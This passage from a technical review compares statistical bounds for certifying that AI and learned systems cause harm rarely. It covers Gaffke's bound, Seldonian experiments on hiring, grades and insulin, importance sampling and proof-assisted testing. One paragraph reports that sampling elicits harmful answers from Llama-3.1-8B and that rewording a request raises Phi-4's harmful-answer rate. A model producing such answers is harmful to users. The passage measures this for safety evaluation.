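Norbert Gaffke's method of 2005 adds one imaginary run with the maximum score and then averages all n + 1 scores with random weights. To get the weights, draw n + 1 numbers from an exponential distribution and divide each by their total. The result (D₀, D₁, …, Dₙ) follows a Dirichlet distribution in which every set of non-negative weights that add up to one is equally likely. Compute

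T = bD₀ + x₁D₁ + … + xₙDₙ,

repeat with fresh weights many times, and take the 1 − α quantile of T as the bound.

For the ten scores used earlier (six zeros and 1, 2, 3 and 4), Student's t gave an upper bound of 1.86. If the highest possible score is 10, Gaffke's bound is 3.4 and Hoeffding's is 4.9. If the scale goes up to 100, Gaffke's bound for the same ten runs rises to 26.6. Gaffke's formula resembles a bootstrap with random weights, but it adds an imaginary run with the worst possible score, so the bound increases with the top of the scale.

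Learned-Miller and Thomas, who rediscovered the method in 2019, explain it through the distribution function F. As in the method of Phan and colleagues, sorted random numbers replace the unknown values of F at the sorted scores. Each draw fixes how much probability lies between two neighbouring scores but not where, so they place all of it at the higher score, and they place all the probability above the largest score at b. The mean of the resulting distribution is T.

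Anderson's proof works because he fixes the band before seeing the data. Gaffke's bound in effect uses a different band for each sample, chosen to make that sample's bound as low as possible. This avoids the waste that Romano and Wolf identified, but it means Anderson's simple proof of validity no longer applies.

On pass/fail data, Gaffke's bound equals the Clopper–Pearson bound. The next table compares the methods at 95% confidence. Its last column uses the typical severity sample, with a maximum of 1,000 and a true mean of 0.11.

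| Method | Harmless runs needed for a mean below 1/1,000 of the maximum | Bound after 1,000 runs with no large harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | about 1.5 million | 39 |
| Anderson (equal-width band) | about 1.5 million | 39 |
| Empirical Bernstein | about 8,600 | 8.6 |
| Betting | 2,995 or more, depending on the stakes | 3.0 or more |
| Phan and colleagues (samples ranked by mean) | 2,995 | 3.0 |
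| Gaffke | 2,995 | 3.0 |

A guaranteed bound that uses no extra randomness needs at least 2,995 harmless runs to certify that average severity is at most a thousandth of the maximum score, because the bound must also hold for pass/fail data.

### The proof of Gaffke's conjecture

For 21 years, nobody could prove that Gaffke's bound has its nominal coverage for every distribution. Learned-Miller and Thomas proved it for scores that take only two values, one of them the maximum, and found no counterexample in simulations. In 2021, Phan and colleagues still listed the bound's coverage as a conjecture, along with that of the Stringer bound, which auditors use.

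Vlassis and Thomas (2026), in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*, proved it in July 2026, in a paper of eight pages. Their theorem concerns independent, non-negative variables X₁, …, Xₙ whose means are all at most 1. With Dirichlet weights as before, define

K = P(X₁D₁ + … + XₙDₙ ≤ 1),

where the probability refers only to the weights. Then P(K ≤ α) ≤ α for every α and every n, which makes K a valid p-value. To bound harm from above, the certifier applies the theorem to (b − Xᵢ)/(b − m) for each candidate mean m and rules out m if K ≤ α. The values that survive end at the 1 − α quantile of T.

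The variables need not have the same distribution, so the theorem also covers tests in which conditions vary from run to run. However, if the expected harm varies too, rejecting m shows only that at least one run has an expected harm below m. The theorem then guarantees only that the bound lies above the smallest expected harm, but a certifier usually cares about the average or maximum.

Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible*, proved that some other valid method is never worse than Gaffke's and sometimes better. They constructed an improved test for two observations. With values of 0.5 and 2 and a hypothesised mean of at most 1, it lowers the p-value from 0.667 to 0.618, and it never lowers a p-value by more than 0.052. For three or more observations, their improvement applies only when at most two values differ from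 the hypothesised mean, so it doesn't provide a generally useful shorter interval.

Every bound ranks the possible samples, from those that give the lowest value to those that give the highest. The ranking determines the best valid bound, just as ranking samples by their number of failures determines the Clopper–Pearson bound. In *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound*, Bissias and Learned-Miller (2026) proved that Gaffke's bound is the best one for its own ranking, so a better method must rank some samples differently, as the improved test of Ming and colleagues does. The hardest distributions for Gaffke's ranking are again those with two values, one of them at the end of the scale.

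Zhu and Duchi settled a related conjecture about betting. They proved that if a gambler picks her stake after seeing all the results, but uses the same stake throughout, one divided by her best possible wealth is a valid p-value. This holds even though her expected wealth can exceed 1. Ming and colleagues showed that Gaffke's p-value is never larger than this one. But the betting p-value remains valid under some forms of dependence between runs, and nobody has proved the same for Gaffke's.

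### How much of the trade-off remains

In 2000, Romano and Wolf constructed a guaranteed interval for the mean of bounded scores that has the same limiting width as the normal interval. No guaranteed interval can have a smaller one. They start with a band around the distribution function that has a small chance βₙ of missing the truth. For each distribution in the band, they calculate how far the sample mean could stray from that distribution's mean, and they use the largest of these distances as the margin. They subtract βₙ from the allowed error to preserve the guarantee. As n grows, the band narrows around the true distribution and the margin approaches the normal one.

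This removed the trade-off in theory but not in practice. Romano and Wolf could compute one version of their interval exactly, and found it "much too wide for a reasonable sample". They simulated an approximation that was only moderately wider than the normal interval but lacked a strict guarantee.

Gaffke's interval guarantees coverage, approaches the normal interval's width as the sample grows, and is practical to compute. In simulations by Ming and colleagues with 1,000 observations, its two-sided 95% width was 0.0382 for a 10% failure rate and 0.0367 for uniform scores. The normal interval would be about 0.0372 and 0.0358 wide. For scores tightly clustered around one half, Gaffke's interval was about 13% wider than the normal interval with 1,000 observations and 57% wider with 100. The imaginary run adds a margin proportional to b/n, which makes up more of the width when the scores vary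 little.

Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas brought betting intervals to the same limiting width. Earlier strategies remained wider however large the sample. Theirs sets the stake from the wealth p, as a share of the target, the number of runs left r, and the estimated variance v:

λ = φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / (p√(rv)),

up to the allowed maximum, where φ and Φ are the height and cumulative probability of the normal curve. The gambler bets heavily when she is far from the target or has few runs left, and stops once she reaches it. The intervals were about as narrow as Gaffke's in their simulations, and narrower if a random number lowered the target at the end. With that option, two certifiers with identical data could reach opposite verdicts, which would be hard to defend to a developer.

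In small samples the price of a guarantee now looks modest. Abraham (2026), in *Exact, narrow and fast*, compared Gaffke's interval with eight others for scores of 0, ½ and 1. He calculated the coverage of nominal 95% intervals exactly for 3,321 distributions, except that the betting figures involve some approximation:

| Interval | Lowest coverage, n = 10 | Lowest coverage, n = 30 | Mean width, n = 10 | Mean width, n = 30 |
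|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaffke | 96.3% | 95.4% | 0.472 | 0.268 |
| Betting | 98.2% | 94.6% | 0.592 | 0.323 |
| Anderson | 99.2% | 99.1% | 0.648 | 0.426 |
| Hoeffding | 99.2% | 99.1% | 0.728 | 0.470 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 0.847 |
| Student's t | 11.8% | 31.4% | 0.451 | 0.251 |
| Wald | 11.8% | 31.4% | 0.378 | 0.237 |
| Profile likelihood | 47.7% | 49.3% | 0.377 | 0.236 |
| Bayes, Jeffreys prior | 0% | 0% | 0.377 | 0.234 |

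Gaffke's interval was the narrowest of those with guaranteed coverage, and was on average only 5% to 7% wider than Student's t interval. Abraham also published software that computes it in under a millisecond for scores with a limited set of values, so the approximate methods are no longer more convenient.

Some of the error allowance still goes unused on well-behaved data. Ming and colleagues drew samples of 30 from seven continuous distributions and tested whether the mean exceeded its true value. Gaffke's 5% test gave a false alarm in only 1.6% to 2.8% of samples. It detected a real difference 19% of the time for exponential data whose mean was 20% above the hypothesised value. A threshold adjusted to that particular distribution would have detected it 27% of the time. With 100 observations, the figures were 51% and 58%. These tests correspond to lower bounds on the mean, but they illustrate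 how protecting against every distribution reduces a test's ability to detect real differences.

Like the average coverages discussed earlier, Abraham's average widths give little weight to nearly harmless systems. With rare, severe harm, the gap between Student's t and Gaffke's bound is much larger. For the severity example, samples with a typical number of large harms give these 95% upper bounds:

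| Runs | Large harms in the sample | Student's t | Gaffke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.015 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.126 | 0.128 |

The two methods agree once the sample contains enough large harms, which is also when Student's t becomes reliable. At 1,000 runs they differ by a factor of 200, and a better formula cannot eliminate that difference. A system that causes harm of 1,000 in 0.29% of runs has a mean harm of about 3, but about 5% of the time it completes 1,000 runs without a large harm. Any method that reports a much lower bound must assume that such systems do not occur or accept a higher miss rate.

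The number of runs a certifier needs therefore depends mainly on the ratio of the maximum score b to the limit L. If nearly all runs are harmless, she needs about 3b/L runs. To certify a mean below 0.2 in the severity example, she needs about 15,800 runs without a large harm, slightly more than 3b/L because the small harms account for part of the limit. The system's true mean is 0.11, which is within the limit, but it has only a 21% chance of passing. A plan that allows up to 12 large harms raises the chance to about 77% but takes 102,000 runs.

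## What do experiments on learned systems show about the trade-off?

The earliest direct comparisons come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error. In 2015, Thomas and colleagues tried to improve existing policies using only records of past runs. Their algorithm uses a fifth of the runs to choose one candidate policy and keeps the rest for a safety test. It then calculates a 95% lower bound on the candidate's average reward from the remaining runs and adopts the candidate only if this bound is at least the old policy's estimated average. It tests only one candidate because testing two on the same runs could double the chance of adopting a bad one.

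They tried the test with three bounds. The exact one is a form of the empirical Bernstein bound, applied to importance-weighted rewards after capping the largest. The two approximate ones are Student's t and the BCa bootstrap.

In the mountain car task, a simulated car too weak to climb a hill must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. With 50 recorded runs, the exact version never changed the policy in 100 repetitions. It found improvements with 900 runs, or with 400 when the algorithm also used cross-validation, which checks candidates on held-out parts of the training data. Student's t needed fewer runs than the exact bound, and BCa needed the fewest. In an incremental version that collects new runs with each improved policy, BCa could change the policy after as few as 50 runs. With 5,000 runs, the algorithm found an optimal policy with all three bounds.

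The algorithms rarely adopted a policy worse than the old one. No version did so on a small gridworld, where an agent walks from one corner of a grid to the other, or on a digital marketing task built from a large company's data. On mountain car, each version did so less than 0.6% of the time, compared with the permitted 5%.

These low error rates are weaker evidence for the approximate bounds than they seem. An error occurs only when the search proposes a policy worse than the old one and the bound passes it. If only one candidate in 20 were worse, an algorithm that adopted every candidate would err 5% of the time. The error rates combine these two steps, but a certifier needs to know how often a bound passes an unsafe system. The marketing results also come from only ten repetitions, too few to confirm an error rate below 5%. Finally, these are lower bounds on rewards with a long upper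 tail, and Student's t is conservative in that case.

In the incremental experiments, even the exact version's guarantee held, strictly speaking, only until the first change of policy. To keep its test sets large, this version reused old test data after those data had influenced which policies it tried next. Thomas and colleagues expected their exact bound to be loose enough to outweigh the resulting error.

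### Giving up the guarantee to save data

*Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2017) uses approximate bounds because exact ones need more data than fields such as robotics can supply. Its first method resamples the recorded runs, fits a model of the environment to each resample, and simulates the new policy in that model. The 5th percentile of 2,000 such estimates is the 95% lower bound. The second method uses a model only to reduce the noise in importance-weighted estimates.

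To measure coverage directly, the researchers used one million simulated runs to establish each policy's true average reward, then counted how often the lower bound exceeded it (a miss). They used 400 data sets of each size for mountain car and 100 for a task in which an agent steers around cliffs. Miss rates were close to 5% or below it, except when a data set contained only two runs. Both methods generally gave tighter bounds than earlier bootstraps with the same data. But 100 data sets are too few to measure a miss rate precisely, since five misses are compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

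The good coverage also depended on the scale of the rewards. In mountain car, each step subtracts one point, so total rewards are negative and zero is the best possible score. Most importance weights are close to zero, which pulls most weighted rewards towards that best score. This is probably why the importance-sampling bootstrap gave overconfident bounds when Hanna and colleagues tried it on unscaled rewards. They therefore rescaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so that weights near zero made a policy look worse than it was. A certifier who multiplies harm scores by importance weights has the same problem as with unscaled rewards, because weights near zero make most runs look harmless.

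A wrong model can also bias the bound. In the cliff task, one version fitted a type of model that could not represent the agent's true motion, and its bound settled on the wrong value however many runs it used. The error made the bound too low, which is safe for a lower bound on reward, but Hanna and colleagues warn that such errors can also make the bound too high. They derived a limit on this bias, but it grows with the largest possible reward and is too loose to be worth subtracting. They prefer exact methods when there are enough data.

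### Job applicants and student grades

In their 2019 paper, Thomas and colleagues compared the two kinds of bound on an invented hiring problem. A regression algorithm predicted applicants' aptitude from the quality of their résumés, under the constraint that its average errors for two groups must differ by at most 0.1, with 95% confidence. One version, called Seldonian, used Hoeffding's inequality, and the other, called quasi-Seldonian, used Student's t. In 200 repetitions at each sample size, the Hoeffding version needed about 300,000 applicants to return a solution more than half the time, while the t version needed about 10,000. The Hoeffding version never broke the constraint, and the t version broke it less than 5% of the time.

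The factor of 30 follows from the formulas. With 2.5% of error allowed on each side, Hoeffding's inequality needs about

0.48 × (b/s)²

times as many observations as Student's t for the same margin, where b is now the width of the range of possible values and s is their standard deviation. A factor of 30 corresponds to a range about eight times the standard deviation. For a pass/fail test with a failure rate of one in 1,000, the range is 32 times the standard deviation and the same formula gives a factor of about 480.

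Another experiment used the records of 43,303 students in Brazil to predict university grades from nine entrance exams. Three standard algorithms overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The gap between the average errors was 0.27 to 0.28 grade points. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm, which had to keep the gap within 0.05, held it to 0.03 and always returned a solution.

They ran no Hoeffding version on this task, possibly because its margin would have been too wide. The algorithm pairs men with women and averages the difference between their errors. If actual and predicted grades both lie between 0 and 4, each difference can range from −8 to 8. The safety test had at most about 17,300 pairs, so the Hoeffding margin would be at least 0.165, over three times the permitted gap. Even with an observed gap of zero, passing the test with Hoeffding's inequality would require about 470,000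 students.

The grade experiment does not show how often the t bound fails. Thomas and colleagues trained each algorithm 43,303 times, leaving out a different student each time. Any two of these training sets differ by only two students, so the repetitions amount to little more than a single experiment.

A second experiment on the same students included both versions. The task was now to predict whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, under five definitions of fairness, with 250 repetitions for each amount of training data. Both versions kept violations below 5% throughout. With little data they sometimes had low accuracy or returned no solution, but with more data both consistently returned fair classifiers. The exact version was practical here because the constraints were on rates of yes/no predictions, which have a small range. The permitted gaps were also wide, from 0.15 to 0.35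 for four of the five definitions, and tripling the permitted gap cuts the required data by a factor of nine.

### Insulin doses

The most safety-critical experiment in the 2019 paper concerns type 1 diabetes. Before a meal, a patient injects a dose of insulin that depends on current blood sugar, the size of the meal and two personal settings. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, coma or death. The algorithm chose among 27 regions of possible settings, and was designed to change the existing treatment only if the data showed with enough confidence that low blood sugar would not become more common. Thomas and colleagues ran the experiment in a metabolic simulator that American regulators accept as a substitute for animal trials.

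For one simulated patient, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm sometimes recommended a change after a month of records and always did after about five months. In 200 repetitions, it never made low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often did when it had few records, and it needed about 75 days of data before at least 95% of its recommendations were safe. By then the quasi-Seldonian algorithm was also recommending changes frequently, so its caution caused little delay. When the constraint was on high blood sugar instead, none of the 27 regions was both safe and better than the existing treatment, and the algorithm correctly recommended no change every time.

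The conditions suited Student's t. Each region covers a quarter of the original range of settings, and the algorithm averages only the days whose settings fell within that region. The corrected importance weight is always 1 on those days, so the weights do not create the heavy tails they otherwise can. Each day's score averages a penalty over 1,441 readings, which smooths out brief extremes. The algorithm examines 27 regions and the existing treatment, so it allows each bound only 1/28 of the 5% error, or 0.18%. It also requires that the bounds for the old and new treatments not overlap. The true miss rate of each bound could be several times 0.18% without pushing the overall error rate above 5%.

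Two hundred repetitions without an error give a 95% upper bound of 1.5% on the error rate for this patient and amount of data. Thomas and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten simulated patients and four definitions of harm, and report error rates well below 5% in every case. But they ran only 32 repetitions per setting, and even 32 repetitions without an error give a 95% upper bound of 8.9%.

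The experiments on this problem did not include an exact version. The penalty for low blood sugar can in principle reach 7.2, but its averages in the relevant range of settings lie between about zero and 0.14. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 65,000 days, or 180 years, in a single region to estimate that region's average penalty to within 0.05.

### Are the other assumptions worse?

All three bounds assume that the environment stays the same, so that past runs are a fair guide to future ones. Real environments change, which is why companies often retrain their advertising policies every day. In the 2015 paper, Thomas and colleagues defend approximate bounds by arguing that if this assumption is badly wrong, the further assumption that the sample mean is normally distributed may be a minor problem by comparison.

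For moderately skewed data, a small rise in expected harm after the test can increase a bound's miss rate far more than a normal approximation does. Suppose that a 95% bound is accurate when the certifier computes it, but expected harm later rises by one standard error of the test. The bound then falls below the new mean 26% of the time. With 1,000 runs, one standard error is only about 3% of the standard deviation. By comparison, treating the mean of 1,000 exponentially distributed scores as normal raises the miss rate from 5% to about 5.7%.

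The comparison reverses when harms are rare and large. In the earlier severity example, where one run in 10,000 causes harm of 1,000, a nominal 95% t bound from 1,000 runs misses the true expected harm 90% of the time. A change in the environment would have to raise expected harm more than ninefold, from 0.11 to about 1.04, to make an accurate bound based on the normal curve miss as often. Some environments do change that much, but a certifier would need a specific reason to expect such a change before calling the t bound's error minor.

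The two errors can also occur together, so the argument is wrong to treat them as alternatives. An exact bound removes only one of them. A certifier can respond to a changing environment by monitoring the system or limiting how long a certificate lasts, but neither measure corrects a bound that was too low when she issued it.

None of these experiments tested the defence where it is weakest, which is when a catastrophe is so rare that most data sets would lack it. They bounded average rewards, prediction errors and blood sugar penalties. The cliff task of Hanna and colleagues comes closest, because a fall carries a large penalty. But the old policy in that task was a noisier version of the new one, so the records probably contained more falls than the new policy would cause.

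### Later evidence on fairness and medical images

Student's t remains common in this line of work. In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models that turn personal data into representations, which are compressed descriptions that other programs can use to make predictions. They wanted 90% confidence that no such program could give positive predictions to two groups at rates differing by more than a chosen limit. To test a representation, they trained an adversary to infer a person's group from it and used Student's t to bound the gap between groups in the adversary's predictions.

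On three data sets of 41,000 to 195,000 people, the method returned a solution in at least 90% of repetitions and respected the limit in at least 90%. Luo and colleagues also tried Hoeffding's inequality and found it too conservative to be useful. For the smallest data set, the fairness test had about 800 pairs of people from the two groups, which gives a likely Hoeffding margin of 0.086. With that margin, the test could not have certified even a perfectly fair representation at two of their four limits, 0.04 and 0.08.

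The adversary's predictions are yes or no, so exact binomial bounds also apply. One could calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for each group and compare the upper end of one with the lower end of the other. If the adversary answered yes for a third of each group, the combined margin would be about 0.06, which is below the 0.08 limit but above the 0.04 limit. Part of the disadvantage that Luo and colleagues attributed to guaranteed bounds came from their choice of Hoeffding's inequality.

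Luo and colleagues' evidence that Student's t is adequate is also thin, because they used only 20 repetitions per setting. If the true miss rate were 20%, twice the promised level, a set of 20 would still contain two or fewer violations about one time in five. The guarantee also assumes the best possible adversary, but they could only train a good one.

*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) studied confidence intervals on 12 tasks in which models outline structures in images and 12 in which models classify images, with 19 trained models for each type of task. The number of cases needed for reliable coverage ranged from a few dozen to several thousand across performance measures and ways of averaging them. Averages that weight every class equally needed more cases than averages that weight every case equally, because a rare class then counts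 as much as a common one. A few cases can therefore have a large influence on the average, just as a few large harms can on average harm.

This range makes any general rule about a sufficient sample size hard to defend. André and colleagues also point out that measured coverage can mislead. If a statistic takes the same value in every sample, each interval shrinks to a point and appears correct 100% of the time, which hides the uncertainty about unseen cases. More generally, any study that draws its samples from a fixed data set treats that data set as the whole population. A failure absent from the data set cannot cause a miss, so such studies cannot show how well a bound accounts for failures rarer than those recorded.

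### Where exact bounds are affordable

Software verification has moved towards methods with guaranteed coverage. In statistical model checking, engineers simulate a probabilistic model of a system many times to estimate, for example, its probability of reaching a failure state. The models are usually built by hand rather than learned, but the statistical problem is the same. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) found that many tools use either intervals based on the central limit theorem, which miss the true value more often than their stated error rate, or exact bounds that are needlessly loose. The researchers require nominal coverage at every true probability, not just on average, and recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval.

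Their figures show that that guarantee can require few extra runs. To estimate any probability to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, the Clopper–Pearson interval needs at most 9,701 runs, about 1% more than the 9,604 the Wald formula needs in its worst case. The Okamoto bound, a version of Hoeffding's inequality for pass/fail data that most of the sound tools use, needs 18,445. Judging exact methods by the Okamoto bound would therefore suggest that a guarantee nearly doubles the number of runs.

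Budde and colleagues also show that an exact formula does not guarantee the promised coverage if the stopping rule depends on the results. Some tools recompute the interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough. Coverage then sometimes falls too low, even with the Clopper–Pearson formula, because the width of the interval depends on the observed failure rate.

For expected rewards, which correspond to severity scores, they need a known maximum. When a run has a fixed number of steps, they can derive one from the highest reward that the text of the model assigns to any state, and then apply the inequality behind Anderson's bound. For runs of unlimited length, they prove that a limit exists that would work in theory, but it is too large to be practical. They instead use guaranteed lower bounds that approach the true value as the number of runs grows. These don't help someone certifying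 harm, who needs an upper bound.

Exact binomial bounds are also routine in randomized smoothing, a technique for protecting image classifiers against small malicious changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave it its standard form in 2019. They add random noise to an image many times, count how often the classifier gives its most common answer, and calculate a Clopper–Pearson lower bound p on the probability of that answer. If p is above one half, no change to the image of size less than

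σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority answer, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. They used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and a permitted error of 0.1%. If the classifier gives the same answer for every copy, p is 0.99993 and the certified size is 3.8σ. Ten times as many copies would raise it only to about 4.35σ. Each copy takes one pass through the classifier, so a large sample costs little. The certificate covers a single image, however, and does not limit the classifier's failure rate in use.

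### What decided the choice

Researchers' choice of bound depended heavily on how easily they could get more observations. In model checking and randomized smoothing, a computer can quickly generate thousands more. In the insulin problem, each observation represents a day of a patient's life, and the Brazilian records covered a limited number of students. Researchers with a fixed data set had to choose between an approximate bound and no solution, and most chose the approximate bound.

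The other main factor was how wide the range of possible scores was compared with their usual variation. Exact bounds were practical for yes/no outcomes with generous limits. They needed much more data when a score could be far larger than it usually was, at least with Hoeffding's inequality, the exact method most of these researchers used. For the invented job applicants, Gaffke's bound would probably have been only a few percent wider than Student's t, so most of the thirtyfold difference in data would disappear.

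For insulin, Gaffke's bound would cut the requirement from 65,000 days per region to at least 900, but that is still more than the t version needed, which always found a solution with about five months of records in total. Most of the 900 days are needed to allow for days with the maximum penalty of 7.2, which would require a blood sugar of zero all day. If doctors could justify a maximum of 1, about 130 days might be enough.

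## Can better sampling, proof or prior evidence reduce the number of trials?

A certifier who draws her trials from ordinary use and knows nothing else about the system needs about 3/L failure-free trials to certify that the failure rate is at most L, however good her formula is. To use fewer trials, she needs more information, such as where failures occur, which inputs cannot cause a failure, how reliable similar systems have been, or how often the system comes close to failing. Some of these additions keep the bound exact, while others replace trials with assumptions that the remaining trials cannot check.

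### Testing where failures are likely

In importance sampling, the tester draws trials from a proposal distribution that favours conditions where she expects failures. She corrects for this by giving each trial an importance weight, which is its probability in ordinary use divided by its probability under the proposal.

Suppose a delivery robot works in heavy rain 1% of the time, fails in 5% of those runs and never fails in dry weather. Its failure rate is 0.0005. The tester draws half her runs from rain alone and half from ordinary use, so 50.5% of all runs take place in rain. Each of these has weight 0.01/0.505, or 0.0198, and each dry run has weight 2. In 2,000 runs she expects about 50 failures, which give an estimate of

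50.5 × 0.0198 / 2,000 = 0.0005.

The standard error is 0.00007, compared with 0.0005 for 2,000 ordinary runs, which contain one failure on average. Ordinary sampling needs about 52 times as many runs to reach the same precision.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to estimate how often a language model gives a harmful answer to a single query. They sampled from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then reweighted the answers to correct for the alteration. This matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Checking one answer per query can miss rare harmful answers. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% produced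 at least one.

That comparison left out queries for which brute force had found no harmful answers, so it doesn't test the method on the rarest failures. The method also needs access to the model's weights and gives an estimate without a guaranteed upper bound. An estimate for one query is a poor guide to how often the model fails in use. Rewording one request raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

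### When the proposal misses a failure region

Suppose the robot also fails in 20% of its runs through tunnels, which make up another 1% of use. Its overall failure rate is then 0.0025, five times as high as before. A tester who draws only from rain will still get an estimate of about 0.0005 with a small standard error. If she draws half her 2,000 runs from ordinary use, she can expect two tunnel failures, each of which adds 0.001 to the estimate. But about 14% of such tests contain no tunnel failures, and their results look as stable as they would if the robot never failed in tunnels.

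Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proved that this error can be large and go undetected. For example, if an input follows the standard normal curve and the system fails when the input is above 4 or below −3, the failure rate is 0.00138. A tester who knows only about the upper region and centres her proposal at 4 will draw an input below −3 about once in 800 billion runs. Her estimate settles at 0.00003, which is 44 times too low, yet after 10,000 runs its apparent standard error is only 2% of the estimate.

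Methods that search for failures automatically can have the same problem. One common type repeatedly shifts the proposal towards the failures it has already found. Another, called splitting, breaks a rare event into more likely steps and estimates the probability of each step separately. If a tenth of the runs at each level of severity reach the next, an event four steps away has probability one in 10,000. Arief and colleagues show that both types can concentrate on one failure region and overlook another.

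The paper's own method, called certifiable, is designed so that its estimate of the failure rate errs on the high side. In the first stage, the tester runs the system on inputs spread across the whole space and trains a classifier to separate failures from successes. She then adjusts the classifier to label an input safe only if it is milder in every respect than one the system has already handled. In the second stage, she uses importance sampling to estimate how often inputs fall in the region not labelled safe, with a separate proposal centre for each part of that region. This stage needs no further runs of the system.

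The first stage never labels a failure as safe, provided that a system that fails in one situation also fails in every situation at least as severe. A car that brakes too late at 60 km/h but correctly at 80 would violate this condition. The tester must also know the distribution of inputs, which the theory assumes is normal or similarly light-tailed. Under these conditions, the number of runs in the second stage grows only slowly as failures become rarer. This result gives the rate of growth but not the number of runs needed for a particular limit.

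Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used splitting to estimate how often language models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. They obtained estimates with as few as 200 evaluations, even for models they could query only from outside. But they generated the prompts from random numbers, with a second language model supplying the vocabulary. They describe the probabilities as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence", so a certifier cannot compare them with a limit on how often a model fails in use.

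### What an exact bound adds to importance sampling

In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) derived a bound that holds at every sample size, even if the proposal misses some failures. They learn a failure-prone region and draw a share s of the runs from it. Drawing the rest from ordinary use keeps every weight at or below W = 1/(1 − s). Each run's weighted result then lies between 0 and W, so the empirical Bernstein bound for severity scores applies, with W as the maximum score.

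For the robot that fails only in rain, 2,000 runs typically give a 95% bound of

0.0005 + 0.0002 + 0.0086 = 0.0093.

The first term is the estimate, and the second allows for the variation in the sample. Nearly all of the bound comes from the last term, which allows for something like the tunnels. The Clopper–Pearson bound after 2,000 ordinary runs with one failure is 0.0024, about a quarter as high. To bring the weighted bound below a limit of one in 1,000, the tester needs about 38,000 runs. An ordinary test that allows up to 12 failures takes about 19,440 runs and passes this robot 82% of the time. Importance sampling makes the estimate far more precise, but a test using this exact bound needs about twice as many runs as the ordinary test.

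The bound does better when failures are fairly common and the test is large. Dietrich and colleagues simulated a quadrotor, a small four-propeller aircraft, a million times and allowed a one-in-a-million chance that the bound would be wrong. The true failure rate was about 1.37%. Their bound was 1.38%, and the binomial bound was 1.43%. Their learned region missed some failures, but the bound remained valid because 85% of the runs came from ordinary use.

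After a clean test, this bound is about 8.6W/n at 95% confidence. A tighter formula such as Gaffke's would reduce this to about 3W/n, but no exact bound based only on the range of the weighted results can be lower. Since the weights average 1, W is at least 1, so a clean importance-sampling test never gives a bound of this kind below the ordinary 3/n. Each run moved into the rain leaves one fewer in dry weather, where an unknown failure might occur. To save trials and keep the guarantee, the certifier must rule out failures elsewhere by some means other than sampling.

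### Proving most of the inputs safe

If the certifier could prove that the robot never fails in dry weather, she would only need to test it in rain. A limit of one in 1,000 overall would then allow a failure rate of 10% in rain, and 29 clean runs there would replace 2,995 ordinary ones.

Ray and Thakkar give the general rule. Suppose a proof covers all inputs except a share w of use, and let r be the failure rate within that share. The total failure rate is

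p = w × r,

so p is within the limit L if r is at most L/w. By the rule of three, this takes about 3w/L clean runs, all drawn from the unproved share. For a limit of one in a billion, the three billion runs that sampling alone requires fall to three million if the proof leaves one input in 1,000, and to 3,000 if it leaves one in a million. At one run per second, three million runs take five weeks and 3,000 take 50 minutes. If w is itself no more than one in a billion, no sampling is necessary.

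The result is still an exact bound, because the proof has no sampling error and multiplying a Clopper–Pearson bound on r by a known w preserves its coverage.

One example is a small safety monitor that takes whole numbers as inputs, with larger numbers being rarer. It can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, and only under a condition too complicated for an automatic solver to analyze. The solver can still prove that all smaller inputs, which make up 99.43% of use, are safe. To certify a failure rate of at most one in 10,000, a tester then needs 171 failure-free runs on inputs of 50 or more, instead of 29,956 on ordinary inputs.

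Ray and Thakkar built a tool that repeatedly chooses between proving and sampling, picking whichever is expected to narrow the interval more for the effort required. Because these choices depend on earlier results, the tool uses intervals that remain valid whenever it stops, which are somewhat wider than Clopper–Pearson intervals. Of 601 programs from a public verification benchmark, 126 remained after they removed those without variable inputs and those the tool could not process, often because of unsupported operations or endless loops. The tool determined the exact rate for 59 of the 126. It gave a tighter interval than sampling alone for 64 programs and a looser one for 62. The sampling method had an advantage in this comparison because it used Wilson intervals, which do not guarantee coverage.

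The method needs a known distribution of inputs and a program that a solver can analyse. The tool handles integer arithmetic with independent inputs, which excludes large neural networks. A certifier might still apply the idea to a learned system with a conventional safety guard if she can prove that the guard prevents failure in most situations. She would then test the learned part only where the guard offers no protection.

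She may also have to estimate w. Usage logs can help, because she can check whether each recorded input falls in the unproved region without running the system on it. But to show with 97.5% confidence that w is below one in a million, she needs at least 3.7 million recorded inputs. Her bound on r must then also have 97.5% confidence for the combined bound to have 95%.

### Certain lower bounds for language models

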